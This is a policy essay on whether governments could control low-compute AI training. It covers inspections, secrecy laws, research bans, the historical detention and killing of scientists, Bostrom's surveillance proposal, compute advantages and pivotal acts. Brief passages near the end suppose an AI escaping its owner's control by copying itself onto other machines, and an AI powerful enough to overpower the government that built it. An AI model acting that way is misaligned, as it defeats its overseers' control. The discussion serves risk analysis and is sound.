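The deeper difficulty is proving that nothing is hidden. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) compares this problem to the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number by deciding how much uncertainty it could accept, not by a technical calculation. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

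Scher and colleagues cite the same treaty as a precedent for starting with what inspectors can verify. For AI, this would mean monitoring large clusters first and small ones later. That is reasonable if large clusters are the main danger, but if a low-compute breakthrough already exists, the agreement would at first leave out the small clusters that governments are most worried about.

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that attempts to reduce uncertainty about cheating can make an agreement harder to reach. Inspectors who check how a data center uses its chips may also learn how a company trains its models or which sites support the military. Better AI analysis lets them infer more from their data, including data they collected years earlier. Governments therefore restrict access, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Opponents of the agreement use that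 doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes governments worry even more about spying.

He recommends designing inspections so that the finding on whether a site is following the rules can be separated from everything else inspectors might learn. He also wants independent experts to test how much cheating a system would catch. He aims to detect serious cheating early enough to respond, and doesn't expect any of this to prove that nothing is hidden. Learning about a training run after the owner has copied the model would be too late.

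Daley's proposal assumes that a dangerous training run needs many chips, a lot of power and some coordination. He accepts that better algorithms could let a permitted run produce what the limit was meant to prevent. If small clusters were enough for a dangerous run, inspection would also conflict more with secrecy, because inspectors would need access to banks, hospitals, universities and government offices, which all have their own secrets. The inspectors might have only weeks to detect a violation.

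Some AI companies have started to look for limits that don't depend on compute. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how capable AI may become, which could be measured by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic published its own models' results on this measure but argued that it misses much of what makes them capable. A capability limit could apply to a dangerous system however little hardware it needed. But someone would have to train the model before anyone could test it, and the owner of a secret cluster would be unlikely to submit it for testing.

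## Could states control the people and the knowledge instead?

When suitable hardware is common, a government can still try to control the training method and the people who understand it. Governments have tried this with nuclear physics, rockets and cryptography. They have classified discoveries, banned research, hired or detained scientists, and sometimes killed them. These measures can delay others by a few years while only a small group understands an idea, but they achieve little once it is published.

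### Secrecy

Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office orders an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency decides that publishing the patent application would harm national security. According to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a peacetime order lasts at most a year, but the office can renew it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires. Inventors who comply can claim compensation, but disclosing the invention can lead to loss of the patent and up to two years in prison.

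The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. The US government had issued 356 new ones in the previous year, none to private inventors. It has been less successful at imposing secrecy on academics. In 1978 it put an order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but dropped it within months after his university protested.

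A secrecy order can't restrict a researcher who never applies for a patent. Most AI researchers post their papers and code online, and a team that wanted to hide its method would have no reason to show it to the patent office.

The rule for nuclear weapons is much broader. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design or make them is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Congress could pass a similar law for AI methods. But Scher and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional when it applies to private citizens.

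The courts came close to settling this in 1979, when the magazine The Progressive planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) blocked the article anyway, reasoning that a mistaken ban could be reversed but a nuclear war could not. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at a government laboratory then wrote to a senator to point out where the secret had already appeared in print. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it. The government abandoned the case after another newspaper printed a second letter that gave away the secret, and The Progressive ran the article that November.

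Warren worried that the article would help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb. He did not think it would let anyone build one alone, because that takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But if an AI system needs little computing power to train, avoiding dead ends could eliminate most of the work, and someone might be able to build the system at home.

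Secrecy has worked better when rivals didn't know what they were missing. In 1940, physicists in New York found that very pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded them not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and concluded it was unsuitable, which left Germany dependent on heavy water from Norway. But secrecy can also give rivals a clue. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a bomb project. Governments that already suspect a low-compute breakthrough have had a similar clue.

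### Banning the research

A research ban tries to stop people from finding the method in the first place. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques should be illegal. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict several kinds of work:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, including ways that need much less compute
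- distributed training that would work outside monitored sites
- better AI chips, and better ways to make them

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. An international body would decide which restricted projects governments must monitor and which they must forbid. It could also restrict whole approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because those approaches would probably need far less compute.

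To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. This looks manageable for current methods, because the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that an alternative kind of AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Those researchers might also be neuroscientists or mathematicians whom officials had not interviewed.

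States can control publication more easily than private work, and most researchers want legal jobs and public credit. Gene editing is a partly encouraging precedent. Many countries forbid scientists to create babies from edited embryos, and nearly all scientists have complied. In 2018, He Jiankui secretly did so in China, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. His violation did limited harm, but a single violation involving superintelligence could be disastrous.

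In democracies, a ban would also have to survive court challenges. An American federal court ruled in 1996 that computer source code is protected speech, in a case about a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program.

#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban on AI systems based on what they can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most definitions set a higher bar. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system, and individuals who tried could face up to 20 years in prison. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

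According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also lists six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A ban on traits, like the capability limit that OpenAI's leaders proposed, would cover a system that needs little hardware.

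Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use, since the bill's sponsors said in September that current models can automate research and hack into computers. It also objects that the bill would criminalize reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The sponsors might not mind the first point much, because they want to stop frontier development, but it means the ban is far wider than its name suggests.

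The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country because he thinks it is too broad and would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He adds that AI abilities are harder to measure than the bill assumes, which would let an authoritarian government bend the rules. He would rather let companies build more powerful systems once they can show an independent authority that the systems are under control.

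His point about falling behind is especially serious for a low-compute method, because a foreign team could continue the work without first building an industry. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, but the hard part, stopping foreign teams, would still depend on diplomacy. The law would deter a secret team mainly through fear of prison, because such a team wouldn't submit its system for testing.

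Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted endorsements of the bill from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar called for a narrower bill against AI that designs better AI, and hoped some Republicans would support it.

### Recruiting or detaining researchers

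As the Second World War ended, an Allied unit called the Alsos Mission followed the front line through Europe to seize Germany's nuclear scientists and keep them from the Soviet Union. Britain held ten of them without charge for six months at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge with hidden microphones.

The recordings show how much a rival learns just from knowing that something works. When the prisoners heard about Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it was an atomic bomb. About a week later, he gave the others a lecture on how the bomb must have worked, and his explanation was much closer to the truth than his earlier estimates.

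The victors also competed to hire German specialists. The United States brought over about 1,600 in Operation Paperclip, and in October 1946 the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 by force. The Soviet Union held the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe for ten years, during which he helped develop an efficient centrifuge for enriching uranium. His captivity delayed the spread of the centrifuge but did not prevent it. He had to leave his notes behind when he was released in 1956, but he rebuilt the machine from memory in Virginia. European companies developed the design further, and A. Q. Khan took their plans to Pakistan.

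Detention can also drive an expert to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the United States. In 1950 the US government accused him of being a communist. It restricted his movements for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the missile program.

Arresting Khan at the right time might have done more. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that his country had been ready to arrest Khan in 1975, but that the CIA asked it to let him go and watch him. A government could arrest someone like Khan for theft, but it would find it harder to justify arresting a researcher who had only had an idea, unless the idea was already illegal.

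Paying researchers to do something else is less drastic. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists, partly to keep them from selling their skills abroad. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that roughly a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were less willing to go. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do, but these suggest that funding helps keep scientists from taking such work.

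Paying all 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies $1 million a year would also be affordable. It would cost $5 billion a year, less than a third of what Meta's Prometheus data center has cost so far. But the payments would have to continue for as long as the danger lasted, and new graduates would learn the same skills. The payments would also do little to attract someone who expected to own a superintelligence.

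### Killing scientists

Governments have considered killing scientists since at least the Second World War. In December 1944, American intelligence sent Moe Berg to a lecture by Werner Heisenberg in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to an atomic bomb. He wasn't convinced, and the German project was in fact years from success.

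In the early 1960s, Israel sent letter bombs and threats to German engineers who were building rockets for Egypt. Most of the engineers left by the mid-1960s, after West Germany offered them jobs at home. The job offers seem to have mattered a great deal, but how much the violence added is unclear.

Iran is the most extensive case. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four scientists and engineers with links to its nuclear program. Another target, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb and went on to run the country's atomic energy agency. In November 2020, gunfire killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier work on weapons. Most observers blame Israel, which didn't officially admit to these killings. It did acknowledge killing scientists in June 2025, when its air force killed at least 14, including Abbasi. Several died at home with members of their families.

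The killings before 2025 did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, parliament ordered the government to enrich to 20% and restrict inspections, and by April 2021 Iran had reached 60%. This is only partial evidence that the killings failed, because many of the dead were experts on weapon design, and enrichment figures don't measure progress on that. Israel's ambassador to France said the 2025 killings would delay an Iranian bomb by years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, replied that the blueprints still existed and that the next generation of PhD students could work from them. Nobody can separate the effect of the 2025 deaths from that of the bombing in the same weeks.

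Outside a war, killing a scientist in another country violates the victim's right to life and that country's sovereignty. During a war, civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross advised in 2009 that designing weapons generally doesn't count as direct participation. Some of the experts it consulted doubted that this would hold in extreme cases, such as that of nuclear weapons experts during the Second World War. A government afraid of superintelligence would probably claim that its case was extreme too.

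The moral objections to killing AI researchers are stronger than those to killing weapons designers. Many of the researchers would have broken no law and meant no harm. The evidence against them would be secret and possibly wrong, and killing, unlike imprisonment, cannot be reversed if they turn out to be innocent. Killings would also undermine less violent measures, since researchers would have good reason to avoid interviews with foreign inspectors and to seek protection from their own military. The researchers' files would still exist after their deaths, and other states might retaliate by killing researchers in San Francisco or Beijing.

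### Can someone learn the method from a document?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they have never written down and perhaps can't (Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions). A cook who knows by touch when the dough is ready has tacit knowledge. States can control a mostly tacit training method by controlling the few people who know it, but if the method is explicit, one leaked file can defeat every measure described so far.

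In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), Mackenzie and Spinardi drew on interviews with American weapons designers to argue that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on practical skill that the world could lose the ability to make them. The sociologist Harry Collins had found similar evidence in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and each needed contact with people who had already built one.

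The United States had a similar problem with Fogbank, a secret material in some of its warheads. When the country needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who had made Fogbank were gone. New batches failed until engineers discovered that the old process had relied on an impurity that the original makers had not known about.

But experts can overestimate how much others depend on them. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes a project, begun in 1964, in which an American weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. They never had to build it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what building a bomb takes, including uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics,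 and a test site.

For AI, the design is much closer to the product, because the method ends up as a computer program. The inventors may need years of trial and error to find settings that work, but they then save those settings in a file, and anyone with a copy can use them without understanding why they work. nanoGPT, a public program that trains small language models, uses about 300 lines of code to define the model and another 300 to train it. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer is about 15 pages long, and other groups were using the design within months.

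Code is also hard to recall once it is public. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program. Copies soon spread abroad, although US export law classed strong encryption as a weapon. The government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case.

Tacit knowledge would still matter if the developers left only a paper and no working code, or if the method needed constant attention from experts. Current frontier training depends partly on such knowledge, which may help explain why efficiency differs so much between companies. A method like the one Byrnes expects, simple enough for a small team and a few chips, would probably depend on it much less. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament permanent. Skills can erode when experts retire, but this would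 not change a saved program.

### How soon would somebody else find it?

Even perfect secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported 264 cases in which people had independently made the same discovery, 179 with two discoverers, 51 with three, and 34 with more. He concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that someone else would have made many apparently single discoveries if the first discoverer had not published.

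Later work by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton gave chance a larger role, treating the number of people who discover an idea as random and following a Poisson distribution. In that model, the ratio of triple to double discoveries is a third of the average number of discoverers per idea. Merton's figures give a ratio of 0.28 and so an average of about 0.85, which would mean that about 37% of the discoveries made had at least two discoverers. This figure is rough, since lists like Merton's favor famous cases and sometimes count merely similar ideas as the same. But it suggests that a second discovery is likely enough to plan for, though not inevitable.

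Cryptography may be the best precedent for a low-compute method, because its ideas are short and need little equipment. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a practical way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found and published essentially the same method in 1977, so the secrecy delayed its publication by only four years.

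The gap can be shorter when everyone knows that a solution exists. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason step by step, but did not explain the training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method for building a comparable model.

Simple arithmetic illustrates how much a research ban could delay a discovery. Suppose 100 groups are looking for a method and each has a 2% chance of finding it in any year. On average, someone will find it after about six months. If a ban stops 90 of the groups, the average wait rises to five years. But if news of a breakthrough triples each remaining group's chance, the wait falls to 20 months. Removing one team, by arresting or even killing its members, barely changes the result unless that team is far ahead of the others.

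### Bostrom's case for surveillance

Suppose that the method is simple, many people can find it, and one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this kind of situation in his paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis." He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most are white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

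Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but among billions of people a few do. Bostrom argues that civilization in its current "semi-anarchic" condition would probably not survive such a discovery. In this condition, governments can't reliably prevent crimes by individuals or small groups, and no one can reliably solve the worst problems of cooperation between states.

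He argues that governments could survive only with preventive policing that almost never fails. If 10,000 groups were each willing and able to build a dangerous AI, governments would need a 99.9999% chance of catching each one to have a 99% chance of stopping them all. Ordinary policing does not come close to that success rate for any crime.

Bostrom describes an extreme way that states might control people and knowledge. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI would analyze the encrypted recordings and alert human officers, who could intervene before a crime took place. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a news article about the idea, reports his estimate that tags at $140 each would cost less than 1% of the world's annual output. For 8 billion people that comes to $1.1 trillion, less than half of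 what governments spend on their armed forces each year, so money is not the main obstacle.

Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system now. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It describes what it would take to stabilize the world if a black ball turned up. A commenter under *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of the hypothesis, points out that Bostrom makes the strength of the case depend on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. But that condition matters less if governments believe that a low-compute method already exists, because they would think the black ball had already been drawn.

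AI would be harder to police than homemade bombs. A camera can show someone assembling a bomb, but a person training a dangerous model looks like anyone else at a computer, so a surveillance system would have to inspect what runs on every capable machine. The danger would also come from a wider group, including developers who don't want a catastrophe but wrongly believe they can control what they build.

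The most obvious objection is that a government could abuse such a system. A government that could see and hear everyone could find its critics and rivals as easily as rogue developers, and opponents would have almost no way to organize against it. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help a despotic regime take power and keep it permanently. Independent courts and strict limits on the use of recordings might reduce the risk, but the people running the system could remove these safeguards. They would also be well placed to build the forbidden AI themselves.

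Surveillance also has to be nearly universal to work. Bostrom therefore pairs it with effective global governance, since a government that monitored its citizens perfectly could still exempt its own laboratories. If North Korea or Russia refused to take part, other states would have to accept the gap or try to close it with threats. A nuclear power might consider foreign monitoring of every computer in the country worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

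## Would states with large data centers still hold an advantage?

Even if a small team could train a dangerous system on 75 chips, a government with a million chips would still have an advantage, because it could use the same method to train a better system and run far more copies of it. This advantage matters most in a long contest between AI systems, and least when a single copy can cause a catastrophe.

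### The access and performance effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given capability costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better system each year.

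Together, these effects mean that the developer with the largest budget reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the largest developer has newer capabilities that nobody else has, and it may be able to use them to defend against the weaker systems.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that people can use only AI models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Large developers have increased their budgets faster than others and keep some discoveries secret, which widens their lead, but published or stolen weights narrow it.

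A small team with a secret low-compute method would have an advantage that the assumption of equal methods leaves out. Suppose a system's ability depends on the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the method. A team with 100 chips and a method 1,000 times as efficient as everyone else's would be level with a rival that has 100,000 chips, but behind a government with a million. If the team's method were 100,000 times as efficient, it would be ten times ahead of the government until the government learned the method, which would put the government 10,000 times ahead.

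This arithmetic holds only if hardware can make up for a worse method. If Byrnes is right that LLMs lack an essential learning algorithm, the million chips might help little until their owner learned that algorithm.

The performance effect also weakens if ability levels off. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has been nearly worthless since. Nobody knows whether general intelligence has a similar ceiling. Pilz and colleagues think the owner with more computing power could keep a substantial advantage even near a ceiling, because it could run more copies of its AI.

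### A hundred copies against a million

If one copy of the finished system needs one H100 chip, the owner of 100 chips can run 100 copies, and the owner of a million can run a million.

Current models probably average more than one copy per chip. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI ran its models on about 480,000 H100-equivalents. It divided the amount of text the models produced each day by the amount a human worker processes, using both human thinking speed and the text GPT-5 needed to complete software tasks. The result was about 7 million "digital workers", or 15 per chip, though only for tasks that AI could already do. The 90% interval ran from 400,000 to 300 million workers, or 0.8 to 625 per chip.

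Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, in data centers with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per chip, which gives the power figures below:

| H100-equivalents | Copies at one per chip | Digital workers at 15 per chip | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,500 | 110 kilowatts |
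| 1 million | 1 million | 15 million | 1.1 gigawatts |

For scale, *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 forum post, puts the full-time American workforce at 135 million.

Large models also need a minimum amount of hardware to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is one of the strongest open-weight models, although Moonshot acknowledged when announcing it that it trailed the best proprietary ones. The chips running it have to hold all of its weights, about 1.4 terabytes, in fast memory. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. That number is for good service rather than a strict minimum, since the Kimi model card also lists a Dell server that holds eight. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, calculates that 64 chips would cost more than 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) and draw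 about 45 kilowatts. Once the weights are loaded, the same chips can work on many tasks at once.

If a low-compute system required 10^15 operations per second, the middle estimate for the brain, one copy would occupy two or three H100s running at 40% of their top speed. The system might need more or less than this, but the larger owner could still run 10,000 times as many copies, unless the smaller owner had too little hardware to run even one.

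The larger owner could also run fewer copies and let each one think for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) offers the rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by 10 helps about as much as multiplying training compute by 5. By this rule, 10,000 times as much inference would be worth about 630 times as much training. Ord warns that many techniques stop improving well before that point, though AI companies keep finding ways to go further.

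### When do numbers decide the outcome?

Running more copies of an AI helps most when a job divides into many separate parts, such as checking millions of programs for security flaws. It also helps in direct contests where a small lead wins most of the prize, as in financial trading.

Research is harder to divide among copies, because they duplicate one another's work and wait for the same experiments. If research speed grew only with the square root of the number of copies, 10,000 times as many copies would work 100 times as fast. A small team with a year's head start would then lose its lead less than four days after the government got the method. If speed grew with the fourth root, catching up would take about six weeks. It would take longer than these figures suggest for anything that involves growing cells or building factories.

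Software security is an intermediate case. Suppose a government's million AI copies find every flaw in the country's software on the first day, but users take a month to install the fixes. A small team that finds one flaw every ten days would still find about three it could use before the month was over. The government's extra copies can't help much unless they also get people to install fixes faster.

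A year's head start is also enough for a team that needs to succeed only once. *Small models, big threats* (2026) makes this point about biology, where designing and releasing a pathogen may be much easier than making a vaccine and getting it to a whole population, even if public institutions have far more compute. Some of the relevant tools already need little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues.

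An AI system that escaped its owner's control might copy itself onto other people's machines, so the number of chips its owner had bought would no longer limit it. A government with a million chips might be able to contain the system if it noticed the escape early enough.

### Could a saboteur attack the running system?

Large-scale inference gives a saboteur a visible target after training is over. A small developer that wanted to turn its system into military or economic power might need to rent, buy or seize hundreds of thousands of chips. Data centers that use a gigawatt of electricity are hard to hide, and other states could threaten to destroy them. The threat might deter large-scale use of the system even though it couldn't deter the training.

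Inference is less vulnerable to sabotage than a training run. Ord points out that companies can spread inference over different locations much more easily than training. A million chips spread over 1,000 sites would draw about 1.1 megawatts per site, and a building drawing that much power can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital. A strike on half the sites would leave half the copies of the AI running.

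The larger owner's lead would therefore survive a lot of sabotage. If an attacker destroyed 90% of a million chips, the owner could still run 100,000 copies, 1,000 times as many as the team with 100 chips. The attacker would have to destroy 99.99% of the chips to eliminate the lead.

Inspectors could try to control what large data centers run. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that limits on training compute are still useful for initial screening but can't work alone, because developers can now make a finished model more capable by using more computing power for inference. A rule about inference might be the only rule a large data center would have to break to run a dangerous system trained with little compute. To enforce it, inspectors would need the job records that MIRI's draft treaty already provides for, because they couldn't tell from outside whether a data center had switched from serving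 customers to running the dangerous system.

### Using the lead against other projects

A government with a lot of compute could respond to a small foreign project by copying its method. A million H100s at 40% of their top speed perform 10^24 operations in about 42 minutes, if the method can use that many chips at once. If the government knew only that such a method existed, it could search for it by running more than 13,000 experiments in parallel, each with 75 chips for a year, though it might run out of ideas worth testing long before it ran out of chips.

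Copying would stop the small team from getting far ahead, but it wouldn't make the team's system safer. It would also create a second dangerous system, which the government would have to control and protect from thieves.

The government could then use its AI to look for other projects. The chips not held by the five largest owners could form 77,000 clusters of 75 chips each, and with 15 million digital workers, the government could assign almost 200 to each cluster. These workers could compare sales records, electricity bills, researchers' careers and intercepted messages far more thoroughly than any human agency. This would probably catch careless teams but be less effective against careful ones, because more analysis doesn't help when nobody has collected the evidence. AI hackers also couldn't easily reach an offline server room, so a government would have to send police or soldiers.

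Few governments could try this. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but private companies own nearly all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so taking a million would disrupt services many people use. China has much less compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that a major Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

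### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky described the most extreme form of enforcement in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expected that a few years after the first group became able to destroy the world with AGI, several others would be able to as well. He therefore thought that the first group with a powerful AI it could control would have to use it for a "pivotal act", an action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that kills everybody.

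Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example of an action that would stop others from building dangerous AI was to build microscopic machines that melt every GPU. He used it to illustrate how drastic the action would have to be, and didn't recommend it as a plan. If training needed very little compute, even this might not be enough, because many ordinary processors could do the same work more slowly.

The enforcer would have to trust its own AI completely, because an AI that could disable every other project in the world could presumably also overpower the government that built it. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* accepts that stopping other projects is the obvious use for a first AGI, but argues that doing so safely looks very difficult with a system that doesn't value human life. Yudkowsky's own pessimism about controlling such systems makes the idea hard to use as policy.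 A government could use weaker AI that only searches for suspicious sites. That would require much less trust, but it wouldn't give the government a reliable monopoly.

Rivals would also have reason to attack first. Trying to disable everyone else's AI is about as clear an example as there could be of the bids for dominance that MAIM is meant to deter. The enforcer would also run this effort from large data centers, which rivals could find more easily than the enforcer could find small projects. The United States and China could reduce this danger by enforcing the rules together, but each would then have to trust an AI that the other had helped to build.

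The method might also spread before enforcement began. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from getting them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave its design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors to make plutonium. Someone who stole a low-compute training method wouldn't need to build anything comparable, and someone else might rediscover the method.

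Joint enforcement with limited AI tools seems more realistic than a pivotal act. The tools could speed up inspections and help police find illegal clusters, though some projects would probably go undetected.

### Limiting the harm instead

Governments can also prepare for the systems they fail to stop. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends more of this preparation alongside attempts to restrict what AI can do. For example, DNA companies can refuse suspicious orders, and hospitals can practice working without their computers.

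Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a similar argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) against the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. She distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced AI from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Governments can watch the few developers large enough to build the most advanced AI. But because of the access effect, keeping people away from a fixed capability would require more and more surveillance.

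She proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first system with a dangerous capability and widespread access to such systems. During that time, governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, develop vaccines that work against many viruses and help power companies improve their security. She favors modest restrictions on access to lengthen the buffer.

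The length of the buffer depends on how much computing power the first dangerous system needs and who finds the method. If the first system takes 10^27 FLOP, then under MIRI's forecast for catching up, defenders have about 2.3 years before 10^24 FLOP is enough. If the first system needs only 10^24 FLOP, the buffer lasts only as long as the method stays secret. If a hostile team finds the method first, there is no buffer, and only defenses that already exist will help.

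That is a good reason to build general defenses early, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* considers resilience particularly important where prevention is difficult, and suggests that preparing for AI-enabled terrorism may be crucial within months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which is about open-weight models, also says there is only a short time to prepare while the threats are still limited. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure how well a society could cope, which would help governments decide what to fix first.

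Adaptation has a big practical advantage over sabotage, because it doesn't require anyone to find the project. A stockpile of masks is useful whether a pathogen came from a hidden AI system, an open-weight model or an animal. Adaptation also threatens nobody. A government that has prepared expects less harm from a hidden project, so it needs stronger evidence before a preventive attack looks worthwhile.

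Defenses such as screening DNA orders and repairing software work best against people who misuse a system with limited abilities. Each blocks particular kinds of attack, and a hostile superintelligence could look for one that nobody had thought of. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI that escapes human control, and that she would be pessimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years.
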